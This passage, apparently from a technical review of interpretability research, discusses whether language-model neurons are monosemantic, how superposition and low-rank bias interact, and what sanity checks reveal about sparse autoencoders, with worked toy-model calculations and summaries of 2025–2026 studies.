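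A transcoder trains only on the layer's inputs and outputs, so its match with the neurons is informative. But the match doesn't show that the neurons correspond to concepts. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a transcoder can imitate that sum well by copying the strongest neurons, whatever they respond to.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neurons may be the only stable structure that transcoders find, but their counts are less clear-cut. In dictionaries with about 32,000 features, 9,800 features reappeared after retraining from a different random start, and 7,600 of those matched single neurons. In dictionaries with a million features, 22,000 reappeared, but only 10,500 of those matched single neurons. More than half of the stable features in the largest dictionaries therefore did not match single neurons, although these unmatched features made up only about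 1% of all features in the dictionary.

Individual neurons were also poor detectors of specific phrases. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the best neuron did so 20.1% of the time. If such phrases count as features, most of them don't have their own neuron.

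### Does each neuron have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim for neurons, though as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier scores were much lower. In 2023, a rater gave the median neuron of a one-layer language model 0 points out of 14, and an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

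The models, the tools and the criteria have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from cleaner neurons. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also helps, because a neuron with one meaning for each sign becomes two clean units. Cammarata warns that the share of clean neurons depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

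Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. But almost any two things look related once we search for a connection. The idea would be easier to test if researchers used a half-trained neuron to predict what it would respond to later, and then checked the prediction.

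The essay's evidence from image models is closer to an experiment. InceptionV1, the classifier used in much of the early work, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

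Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, judged neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They found that this contribution combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B mixes computer security with religion when judged by its inputs, but its output has the single function of adding the word "John". It does this when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

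So the 1% doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Looking at outputs is better for learning how a neuron affects the prediction, but a neuron used to detect a topic needs to fire on little else. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

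They also addressed the other two reasons for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

### Can a short description predict a neuron?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and grouped each neuron's firings by the other parts of the model involved. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. They used random directions as baselines, because finding a few clear groups in every direction wouldn't show that neurons are special.

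AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating the activations token by token is harder. When the neuron was strongly active, replacing it with its simulation undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing it.

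These results mostly concern strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same limit in other models. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but examples from the neuron's full range were clearly harder.

The choice of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation of the model's internals would be most useful in these cases.

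### How many neurons does a prediction need?

For each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects experts with a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

Part of this concentration would exist without any learning. In a list of 4,096 Gaussian random numbers, the 320 largest in magnitude (7.8%) account for about 38% of the sum of squares. If each entry is instead the product of two independent Gaussian numbers, a crude stand-in for an untrained gated neuron, the top 320 account for about 62%. The small rise in loss is therefore stronger evidence of learned concentration in a layer of ungated neurons than in a gated one.

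In November 2026, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. For each one, the reply gives the number of neurons that must stay active per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

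| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token, all layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The rise may be partly due to the criterion, because larger models usually have a lower loss and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller amount. The criterion allows a loss of 3 to increase by 0.087, but a loss of 2 by only 0.058. Even so, a researcher who wanted to follow a whole prediction in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to read hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the prediction would be hard to understand even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

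inneratom-ai also pointed out that the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had left one expert, which handles every token, untouched. Counting it, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all of them compete for a place, 12% are enough for the same loss.

Neurons in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but a router decides which tokens each expert receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

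Despite its title, the reply doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns what neurons respond to, not how many of them a model needs. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the figure.

### Two features in one neuron by chance

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of having too few neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), showed that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

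Their model stores n features in m neurons. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ with one weight per neuron, and the network reads off feature j as ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) when feature i is present. Only one feature is present at a time. The loss rewards reading the right feature as 1 and the others as 0, and adds an L1 penalty of strength λ on the weights. If we ignore interference from other features and constant factors, the size of a weight w in Wᵢ changes at the speed

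(1 − |Wᵢ|²)|w| − λ.

As in a diagonal linear network, the first term is larger for larger weights, because the model multiplies trained weights together. The penalty reduces every weight equally. Weights above a threshold of λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and the rest shrink. With λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.96, the threshold is 0.25. It rises as |Wᵢ|² approaches one, until only one weight is left. The feature then has a single neuron, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

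Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

If each feature is assigned to a neuron uniformly at random, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is 4,950/10,000, or about 0.5, for 100 features and 10,000 neurons. For 10,000 features in the same network, it is about 5,000, although there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

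About half of the collisions disappear during training. If both features have a weight of 1 on the shared neuron, the presence of one also produces a false output for the other, and the resulting error pushes them apart. If the weights are 1 and −1, the false output is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and no error separates the features. With n features and m neurons, this leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest.

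The surviving pairs have opposite signs, so anyone who counted each neuron's poles separately would call all of these neurons clean. The result also depends on the two features in a pair never appearing together. If they did, their contributions to the shared neuron would cancel, which would create pressure during training to separate them.

Mixed responses therefore don't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a set of neuron labels doesn't establish how many features a network represents or how their directions are arranged. By the same reasoning, a network with readable neurons could still have many other features in superposition, as the two-word phrases suggest.

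### Did theory predict readable neurons?

Theory gave a reason to look at neurons before the outputs of MLP layers, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The 100-fold difference in circuit size fits this well, but it reflects the architecture, not a bias of gradient descent. Theorems about two-layer networks predict few distinct neurons, but not what those neurons would respond to. *Toy Models of Superposition* would, if anything, lead us to expect neurons in language models to each respond to many different things, since most things that text can mention are rare.

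Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures favour sparsity. In their view, gated layers may fit in more features while staying sparse, and mixtures of experts impose sparsity directly. The effect of routing on selectivity supports the claim about mixtures of experts.

None of the 2026 studies of language models tests an implicit bias. Most examine finished networks. Cammarata also followed neurons as they grew during training, but this doesn't show what drives the growth. Readable neurons could come from the data, the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights. Cammarata's retrained image models show that changing the architecture can change readability even when the data stay the same. Lecomte and colleagues analyse what drives training in their small model, where the starting weights determine which features share a neuron. In the version above, an explicit penalty pushes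 the model toward one neuron per feature, so only the choice among sparse solutions is an implicit bias. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can replace the penalty.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a more direct intervention, which was to start the neurons' bias terms (the constants added before the nonlinearity) at negative values. Training then reached local minima with more monosemantic neurons. When each example contained fewer features, the biases lost more of their negative value before the loss began to fall, and the neurons ended up less monosemantic. If large language models behave the same way, negative starting biases would have less effect, because most features are rare in text.

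## Does a bias toward low rank conflict with superposition?

A bias toward low rank does not by itself rule out superposition. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions they span, and even a plane contains infinitely many directions, so many features can each have their own direction in a low-dimensional space. Whether the two conflict depends on how well the network can distinguish features that share a few dimensions, and on whether the pressures that lower rank also remove features.

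### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies a network that compresses a list x of n features into m numbers and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. W has only m rows, so the rank of WᵀW is at most m, however many features the network stores. Training minimises the squared error, and can drop a feature, give it its own dimension, or make it share dimensions with other features.

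Take five features and two dimensions. If the features are active on every input, training keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If all five are equally important and each is active on 5% of inputs, the best solution is a regular pentagon. With columns of length one, the two solutions compare as follows:

| | Two features kept | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Features stored | 2 | 5 |
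| Rank of WᵀW | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank of WᵀW | 2 | 2 |
| Nonzero singular values of WᵀW | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Nuclear norm of WᵀW | 2 | 5 |

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the negative entries, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31s. With columns of squared length 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Weaker activations come out too small. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.28.

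The pentagon fails badly when features 1 and 3 are both fully active. Their sum points in the direction of feature 2, so the output is 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for features 1 and 3. But when each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) give a simple argument for why such errors are worth accepting when features are sparse. Suppose one dimension already stores one feature with weight 1, and we add a second with weight −1. As in Lecomte and colleagues' model, the two interfere only when both are active, and the weaker one's value is then missing from both outputs. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, storing the second removes p/3 − p²/4 of the average squared error, while interference adds p²/3. Sharing the dimension reduces the total error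 whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, it removes 19 times as much error as it adds. Without the ReLU, superposition never reduces the total error, and the network keeps only the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

### How many features fit into a given rank?

A space of r dimensions has room for at most r orthogonal directions. If we allow cosines between −ε and ε, the number can grow exponentially with r, as *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) shows by choosing directions at random. Two random directions exceed the tolerance with probability at most 2e^(−rε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below one if N is at most

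e^(rε²/4).

For 2,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, this guarantees about 485 million directions. Halving the rank to 1,000 reduces the guarantee to its square root, about 22,000, which is still about 22 times the 1,000 remaining dimensions.

The guarantee is weak in lower-dimensional spaces. For 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives fewer than seven directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, notes that such estimates are generally poor below several thousand dimensions, a range that includes the widths of many language models.

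Whether the network can use all these directions depends on how many features are active at once. If there are far more features than dimensions, the average squared cosine between two directions is at least about 1/r. With k features active at strength one, the interference on any other feature is then typically about √(k/r). In 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.1 for ten active features and 0.32 for a hundred. Cutting the rank to 250 doubles both figures. The total number of features hardly affects this typical error, though having more features makes an unusually large error somewhere more likely.

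*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves matching limits for features that are either on or off. With suitable feature directions in d dimensions, a network like the toy model can identify all active features on almost every input if their expected number is at most of order d/log n. It can be guaranteed to do so on *every* input only if at most about √d features are active, because a few combinations of features interfere much more than usual.

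Superposition also does not require a low effective rank. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions. They calculated each feature's share of a dimension, which is 0.4 in the pentagon, and found that the shares added up to nearly the number of dimensions in every model. They proved that if the sum exactly equals the number of dimensions, the features split into groups in separate subspaces, and each group spreads evenly over its subspace. The network then uses all its dimensions. However, all features in the main experiments were equally common and important, so the data did not favor some directions over others.

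### Fewer dimensions or fewer features?

Pressure toward low rank could increase superposition by leaving fewer dimensions for the same features, or reduce it by removing features, starting with the rare ones.

To see how features could disappear, ignore interference and the bias, and let q be the squared length of one feature's column. The average error for that feature is (p/3)(1 − q)², and gradient flow gives

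dq/dt = (8p/3) · q(1 − q).

This is the same kind of growth that makes singular values appear one by one in matrix products. A feature active on 0.5% of inputs takes ten times as long to reach a given length as one active on 5%. If training stops early, the rare feature may still be close to zero, but with enough time it reaches full length.

Weight decay can remove a rare feature permanently. If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss changes the feature's final squared length to 1 − 3λ/(2p), or to zero if p is below 1.5λ. With λ = 0.01, a feature active on 5% of inputs ends with a squared length of 0.7, and any feature active on less than 1.5% disappears.

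The penalty has this effect because the sum of squared weights in W is the nuclear norm of WᵀW. In the table above, this norm equals the number of features, not the number of dimensions. A rank penalty would be the same for the pentagon and the two orthogonal features, but a nuclear-norm penalty favours storing two features. Low rank and superposition are compatible, but the usual way of encouraging low rank can work against superposition.

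Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, showed that weight decay reduces superposition in toy models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. They varied the weight decay coefficient from −1 to 1 and counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than one half. With strong decay, the models represented about as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. With negative coefficients, the models represented nearly all 1,000. This held for many distributions of feature frequency.

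The negative setting pushed every feature vector toward length one rather than simply reversing weight decay, so the optimiser largely imposed the strongest superposition. The positive coefficients are hard to compare with those for language models, because AdamW multiplies the decay by the step size, and the toy models used much larger steps than language models usually do.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives evidence for the opposite effect. It trained image transformers with more dimensions than features, and as weight decay increased, the representations used fewer dimensions and features interfered more. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), solutions to several tasks needed about 4.3 directions with weight decay of 0.5 or more and 6.3 with weight decay of 0.3. But those directions are in parameter space, so they are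 only indirect evidence about features in activations.

These results may differ because the toy models had far too few dimensions for their features, while the image transformers had more than they needed. In the toy models, weight decay could shrink the weights only by shortening or dropping features. In the transformers, it could reduce the spare dimensions and leave the features in place. All three studies varied an explicit penalty, so none of them isolates the effect of implicit bias.

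### A critical width

Guo and colleagues worked out when dropping features is better than tolerating interference. The error from dropping a feature does not depend on the width of the network, while the error from interference falls as the width grows. If an average of E out of n features are active, the two are similar at a width of about

E · log(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives about 265.

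Above the critical width, their trained models represented all features. Below it, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the others had vectors close to zero, even when all were equally common. When frequencies differed, the critical width was larger, and the rare features were the last to be represented as the width increased. Yet the models always represented more features than they had dimensions, and the number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width.

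If a low-rank bias acts like a reduction in width, it can therefore either increase or decrease superposition. As a wide network loses usable dimensions, it first packs the same features more tightly. Below the critical number of dimensions, it loses features faster than dimensions, so superposition decreases. Sparser data lower this threshold. However, Guo and colleagues changed the width directly, and a bias that weakens some directions without removing them may act differently.

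They constrained only the width, and training determined how many features were represented. That number can also depend on the loss. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network had to compute a function of 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. It handled half the features perfectly and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when errors were raised to the fourth power. One error of 1 and sixteen errors of 0.25 have the same sum of squares, but their sums of fourth powers are 1 and about 0.06. A fourth-power loss therefore favours spreading the error over many features, which in this case requires superposition.

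### When features occur together

Independent features are a poor model of language, where "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strong. One dimension can store both, with a weight of 0.71 for each. Each feature then contributes half of its own output and half of the other's, so both outputs are correct. The sum of squared weights is 1, compared with 2 if each feature had a column of length one.

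Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this linear superposition, because the network can recover the features without a ReLU. If the data vary in only m directions, W can project onto them with a sum of squared weights of m, however many features there are. Filtering out interference with a ReLU instead takes a sum close to the number of features. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the projection's sum would be about 200, compared with about 10,000 for the ReLU filtering. Real text is only approximately low-rank, so the projection loses some information and a ReLU is still useful.

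Weight decay can favour low rank while letting many features remain. Prieto and colleagues trained toy models to store which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters faded, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle that reflected the pattern in which they occurred together.

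The low rank here comes from the data, and weight decay makes the network use it. The resulting feature directions are also far from orthogonal, unlike those in the packing argument. Related features overlap because the network uses this low-rank structure, so a large cosine between two features need not mean that the network has too few dimensions to separate them.

### Learning in sequence or in parallel

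The argument that low-rank bias drops rare features depends on networks learning common features first. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this order largely disappears when features share dimensions. They trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law and which were sometimes scaled by different amounts.

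Without superposition, each feature had its own dimension and approached its target at a rate proportional to its frequency. Partway through training, the network had learned about 400 features and had barely started on the rest. With superposition, the network had as few as 128 dimensions for all 1,024 features, and their errors fell together. An update for a common feature also changed the output for rare features that shared its directions.

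Learning in parallel also made the loss fall faster in the middle of training. The loss was roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is training time, for all the frequency distributions tested. Without superposition, it was proportional to 1/t^α, where α depended on the data and could be as low as 0.09. At that rate, halving the loss requires training for about 2,000 times as long, compared with twice as long when the loss is proportional to 1/t. The advantage was temporary, because interference eventually kept the compressed networks from improving further.

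Chen and colleagues imposed superposition in these experiments. A fixed random matrix gave every feature a direction of length one before training, so the network could not drop rare features by shrinking their vectors. The compressed networks also had a ReLU and a bias that the others lacked, and the 1/t rate did not appear without them. When the researchers also trained the random directions, the exponents stayed close to one. But training still began with mixed features, so this result does not show that a network starting close to zero would learn features in parallel.

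### Token directions in language models

The output matrix of a language model has one vector for each token, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Liu and colleagues found that models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, represented their tokens in strong superposition without any special pressure to lengthen the vectors. The average squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m increased. Random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so this scaling alone does not show that training arranged the vectors efficiently.

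Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may be one reason weight decay does not remove rare tokens. To give an unlikely token a low probability, the model needs a vector that points away from the current representation, and a vector of length zero cannot do that. The vocabulary is also fixed before training, so the need to fit more tokens than dimensions comes from the design. Hidden layers have no fixed list of features, so which ones they represent can depend on training.

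Token vectors can also be far from orthogonal. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between the input token vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 dimensions and uses the same vectors for its output. Random directions would average zero. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.054, not far above the 0.036 expected for random directions, so the vectors look like a large shared component plus differences that are closer to random.

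## Do sparse parameters imply sparse, dictionary-like features?

Sparse parameters do not imply sparse features. For example, a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons whose weight matrix is the identity has 99.9% of its weights equal to zero. Each neuron receives one input and is active only when that input is positive. If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, each is positive half the time, so about 500 neurons are active on a typical input vector.

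Dense weights can also produce sparse activations. If every neuron has a random weight vector of length one, with no zeros, and a bias of −2, then on the same inputs each pre-activation is Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. It is positive with probability 2.3%, so only about 23 of the 1,000 neurons are active.

Dictionary sparsity can occur even when every neuron is active. Suppose five neurons represent ten features, and an input contains only two of them. One has strength 2 and direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, and the other has strength 1 and direction (1, −1, 1, −1, 1)/√5. The activation vector is their weighted sum, (3, 1, 3, 1, 3)/√5, which has no zeros even though eight of the ten features are absent.

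| Example | Weights that are zero | Neurons active per input | Sparse in a dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity weights, Gaussian inputs | 99.9% | 50% | No |
| Random weights, bias of −2 | None | 2.3% | Yes, with the neuron axes as the dictionary |
| Two of ten features in five neurons | Any share | 100% | Yes |

Activation sparsity trivially implies dictionary sparsity, because the neuron axes can serve as the dictionary. In the random-weight example, those "features" are random directions in noise.

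Experiments on language models have not found a consistent link either. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set the less important weights of trained models to zero, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain fell from 0.367 to 0.241 when 60% of the weights were zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.356 to 0.487 when 50% were zero. But this much pruning ruined both models, raising Llama's perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583 and Gemma's from 64 to more than 110,000. The results might differ for a network that learned sparse weights during training.

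### The argument step by step

To get from implicit bias to the features that interpretability researchers look for, we need five premises:

1. Gradient descent favours sparse or low-rank solutions in simplified models. Mathematicians have proved this, but for nonlinear networks the proofs need special data, infinite width or other strong assumptions.
2. The same preference operates when developers train large networks. This can fail because the initial weights are too large or because the optimiser has a different bias. Weight decay could also produce the same effects without any implicit bias.
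3. Each input combines a few out of many reusable factors, such as topics, names or grammatical roles. This fails if the inputs are Gaussian noise, or if each one depends on most of the factors at once.
4. The solution that training favours gives each factor its own direction. This can fail because a network can have economical weights without such directions, as the example with identity weights shows. In neural collapse, the directions belong to the labels instead.
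5. A sparse autoencoder recovers those directions and not others that rebuild the activations equally well.

The usual argument leaves out the premise about reusable factors. That premise is a claim about the data, so no theorem about gradient descent can establish it. For example, a diagonal network that starts close to zero finds a sparse solution only if one fits the data.

In the toy model of superposition, how many features share dimensions depends heavily on the data, even when the training algorithm stays the same. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the model with 40 equally important features and 20 dimensions, changing only how often the features were present. When every feature was present in every input, no features shared a dimension. When each feature was absent from 30% of inputs, 74% of the features shared one, and when each was absent from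 80%, no feature had a dimension to itself.

### Sparsity from the data

We may not need an implicit bias to explain dictionary-like features if the data already consist of sparse, reusable factors and the loss rewards a network for tracking them. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) tested how much the inputs matter by imitating the middle MLP layer of three small language models. Some imitations were ordinary MLP layers with fewer neurons, and others had thousands of single-neuron experts, only a few of which were active on each input.

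On activations from real text, the sparse imitations were clearly better than ordinary layers with the same number of active neurons. For two of the models, they sometimes explained as much variance as an ordinary layer with eight times as many active neurons. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, they had almost no advantage.

The layer's weights were the same in both tests, so its sparse structure was not a property of the weights alone. Low rank cannot explain the difference either, because the effective rank of the inputs, computed from their covariance, was also the same.

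Boix-Adsera's theorems suggest why the inputs matter. Suppose a layer copies its input. If the input is always one of d axis vectors, d single-neuron experts can copy it with one active neuron at a time, while an ordinary layer needs d neurons. More generally, if each input is a sum of k directions from a nearly orthogonal dictionary, k active neurons are enough to approximate any linear function. This fails for Gaussian inputs. Wherever the same k neurons are active, the output depends on only k directions of the input, so information in the other directions is lost. Even roughly copying a Gaussian input takes at least d/2 active neurons, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponentially large.

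However, the real activations came from earlier, trained layers, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the sparse structure came from the text or from how training had shaped those layers. The best imitations were also only partly sparse, since half of their active neurons were the same for every input.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has not been trained, so any dictionary features in it must come from the data or the architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested whether the description was good enough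 to pick out the words that activated the feature.

In the larger models, trained and random networks often had similar scores. The scores were close to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each occurrence of a word with new random noise.

One likely reason is that text is sparse before a network processes it, because any particular word is absent from most positions. Random weights can preserve that sparsity. If x = Wf, where f is a sparse list and W is a dictionary, then multiplying by a random matrix R gives

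Rx = (RW)f.

The list f is unchanged, and RW is a new dictionary. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random ReLU layers can make their inputs look sparser. Dictionary sparsity with readable features therefore requires no learning, let alone a bias in how the network learns.

Despite these results, trained networks may still have features of their own. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained models than in the random ones, where they mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that the sparse parts of language happen to match its meaning, while useful concepts in chess need not be sparse.

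More demanding tests can separate trained from random language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw coordinates of transformers. With random weights, none of these features reached the paper's detection threshold in a Qwen or a Gemma model, and 11 did in a Mistral model. Detection scores were 0.60–0.68 in the random models and 0.76–0.84 in the trained ones (chance is 0.5). So the random-network results make high average scores weaker evidence of learned features, but they don't cast doubt on every feature that researchers have found.

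### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed its dictionary at random directions. In another, which they call soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders:

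| Measure | Ordinary | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a true feature can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. In the 2,304-dimensional space used in the main experiments, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Soft-frozen directions can therefore learn to align much more closely with true features than random directions do.

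The fully frozen dictionary is a stricter control, and it did worse on some measures, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on changing facts. But in one comparison it matched the ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts; both had an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. The encoder, which determines when each direction is active, was also still trainable.

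Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The problem is hard because with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about √(20/100), or 0.45. Still, as in the synthetic test by Tang and colleagues, good reconstruction did not mean the autoencoders had found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

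Learned features matter on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used them to match related items in knowledge graphs, program code and formal mathematics, and a random encoder of the same width did worse. However, the random encoder's sparsity was also less well calibrated, and 11% of its features never fired on a test sample.

In the pruning study, Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, and fewer than 4% of the features matched. When they compared an original model with a lightly pruned one, 50–80% often matched, which they interpret as features surviving the pruning. But they used the same random seed for both autoencoders in these comparisons, so the two probably started from the same directions. That shared start may account for much of the agreement. It could also explain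 why rare features seemed to survive pruning better than common ones, since rare features receive fewer updates and so stay closer to where they began.

The objective of a sparse autoencoder also limits which features it can find. Dorrell (2026, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*) proved that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. If a network had one direction for animals and another for dogs, an optimal autoencoder would have to divide them differently, perhaps into dogs and other animals. Independent sparse factors do not have this problem. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *Projecting Assumptions*) found that different types of autoencoder miss different concepts. For example, those that keep a fixed number of features per input have trouble when some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

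### What an implicit bias could add

Even if the factors come from the data, an implicit bias could determine whether a network reuses them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained a linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats. Each format had its own trained layer, and all the formats shared a hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible input-output pairs.

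Stochastic gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly. With gradient descent, the shared layer had a rank of about four, and the network also translated the other 35 pairs correctly. With simplified Muon, the effective rank was much higher, and the network mostly failed on new pairs. The network trained by gradient descent could use the same four directions for every format, while the one trained by simplified Muon could have a different direction for the number 3 in each format. Since the data and architecture were the same, the training algorithm determined whether the parts were reusable.

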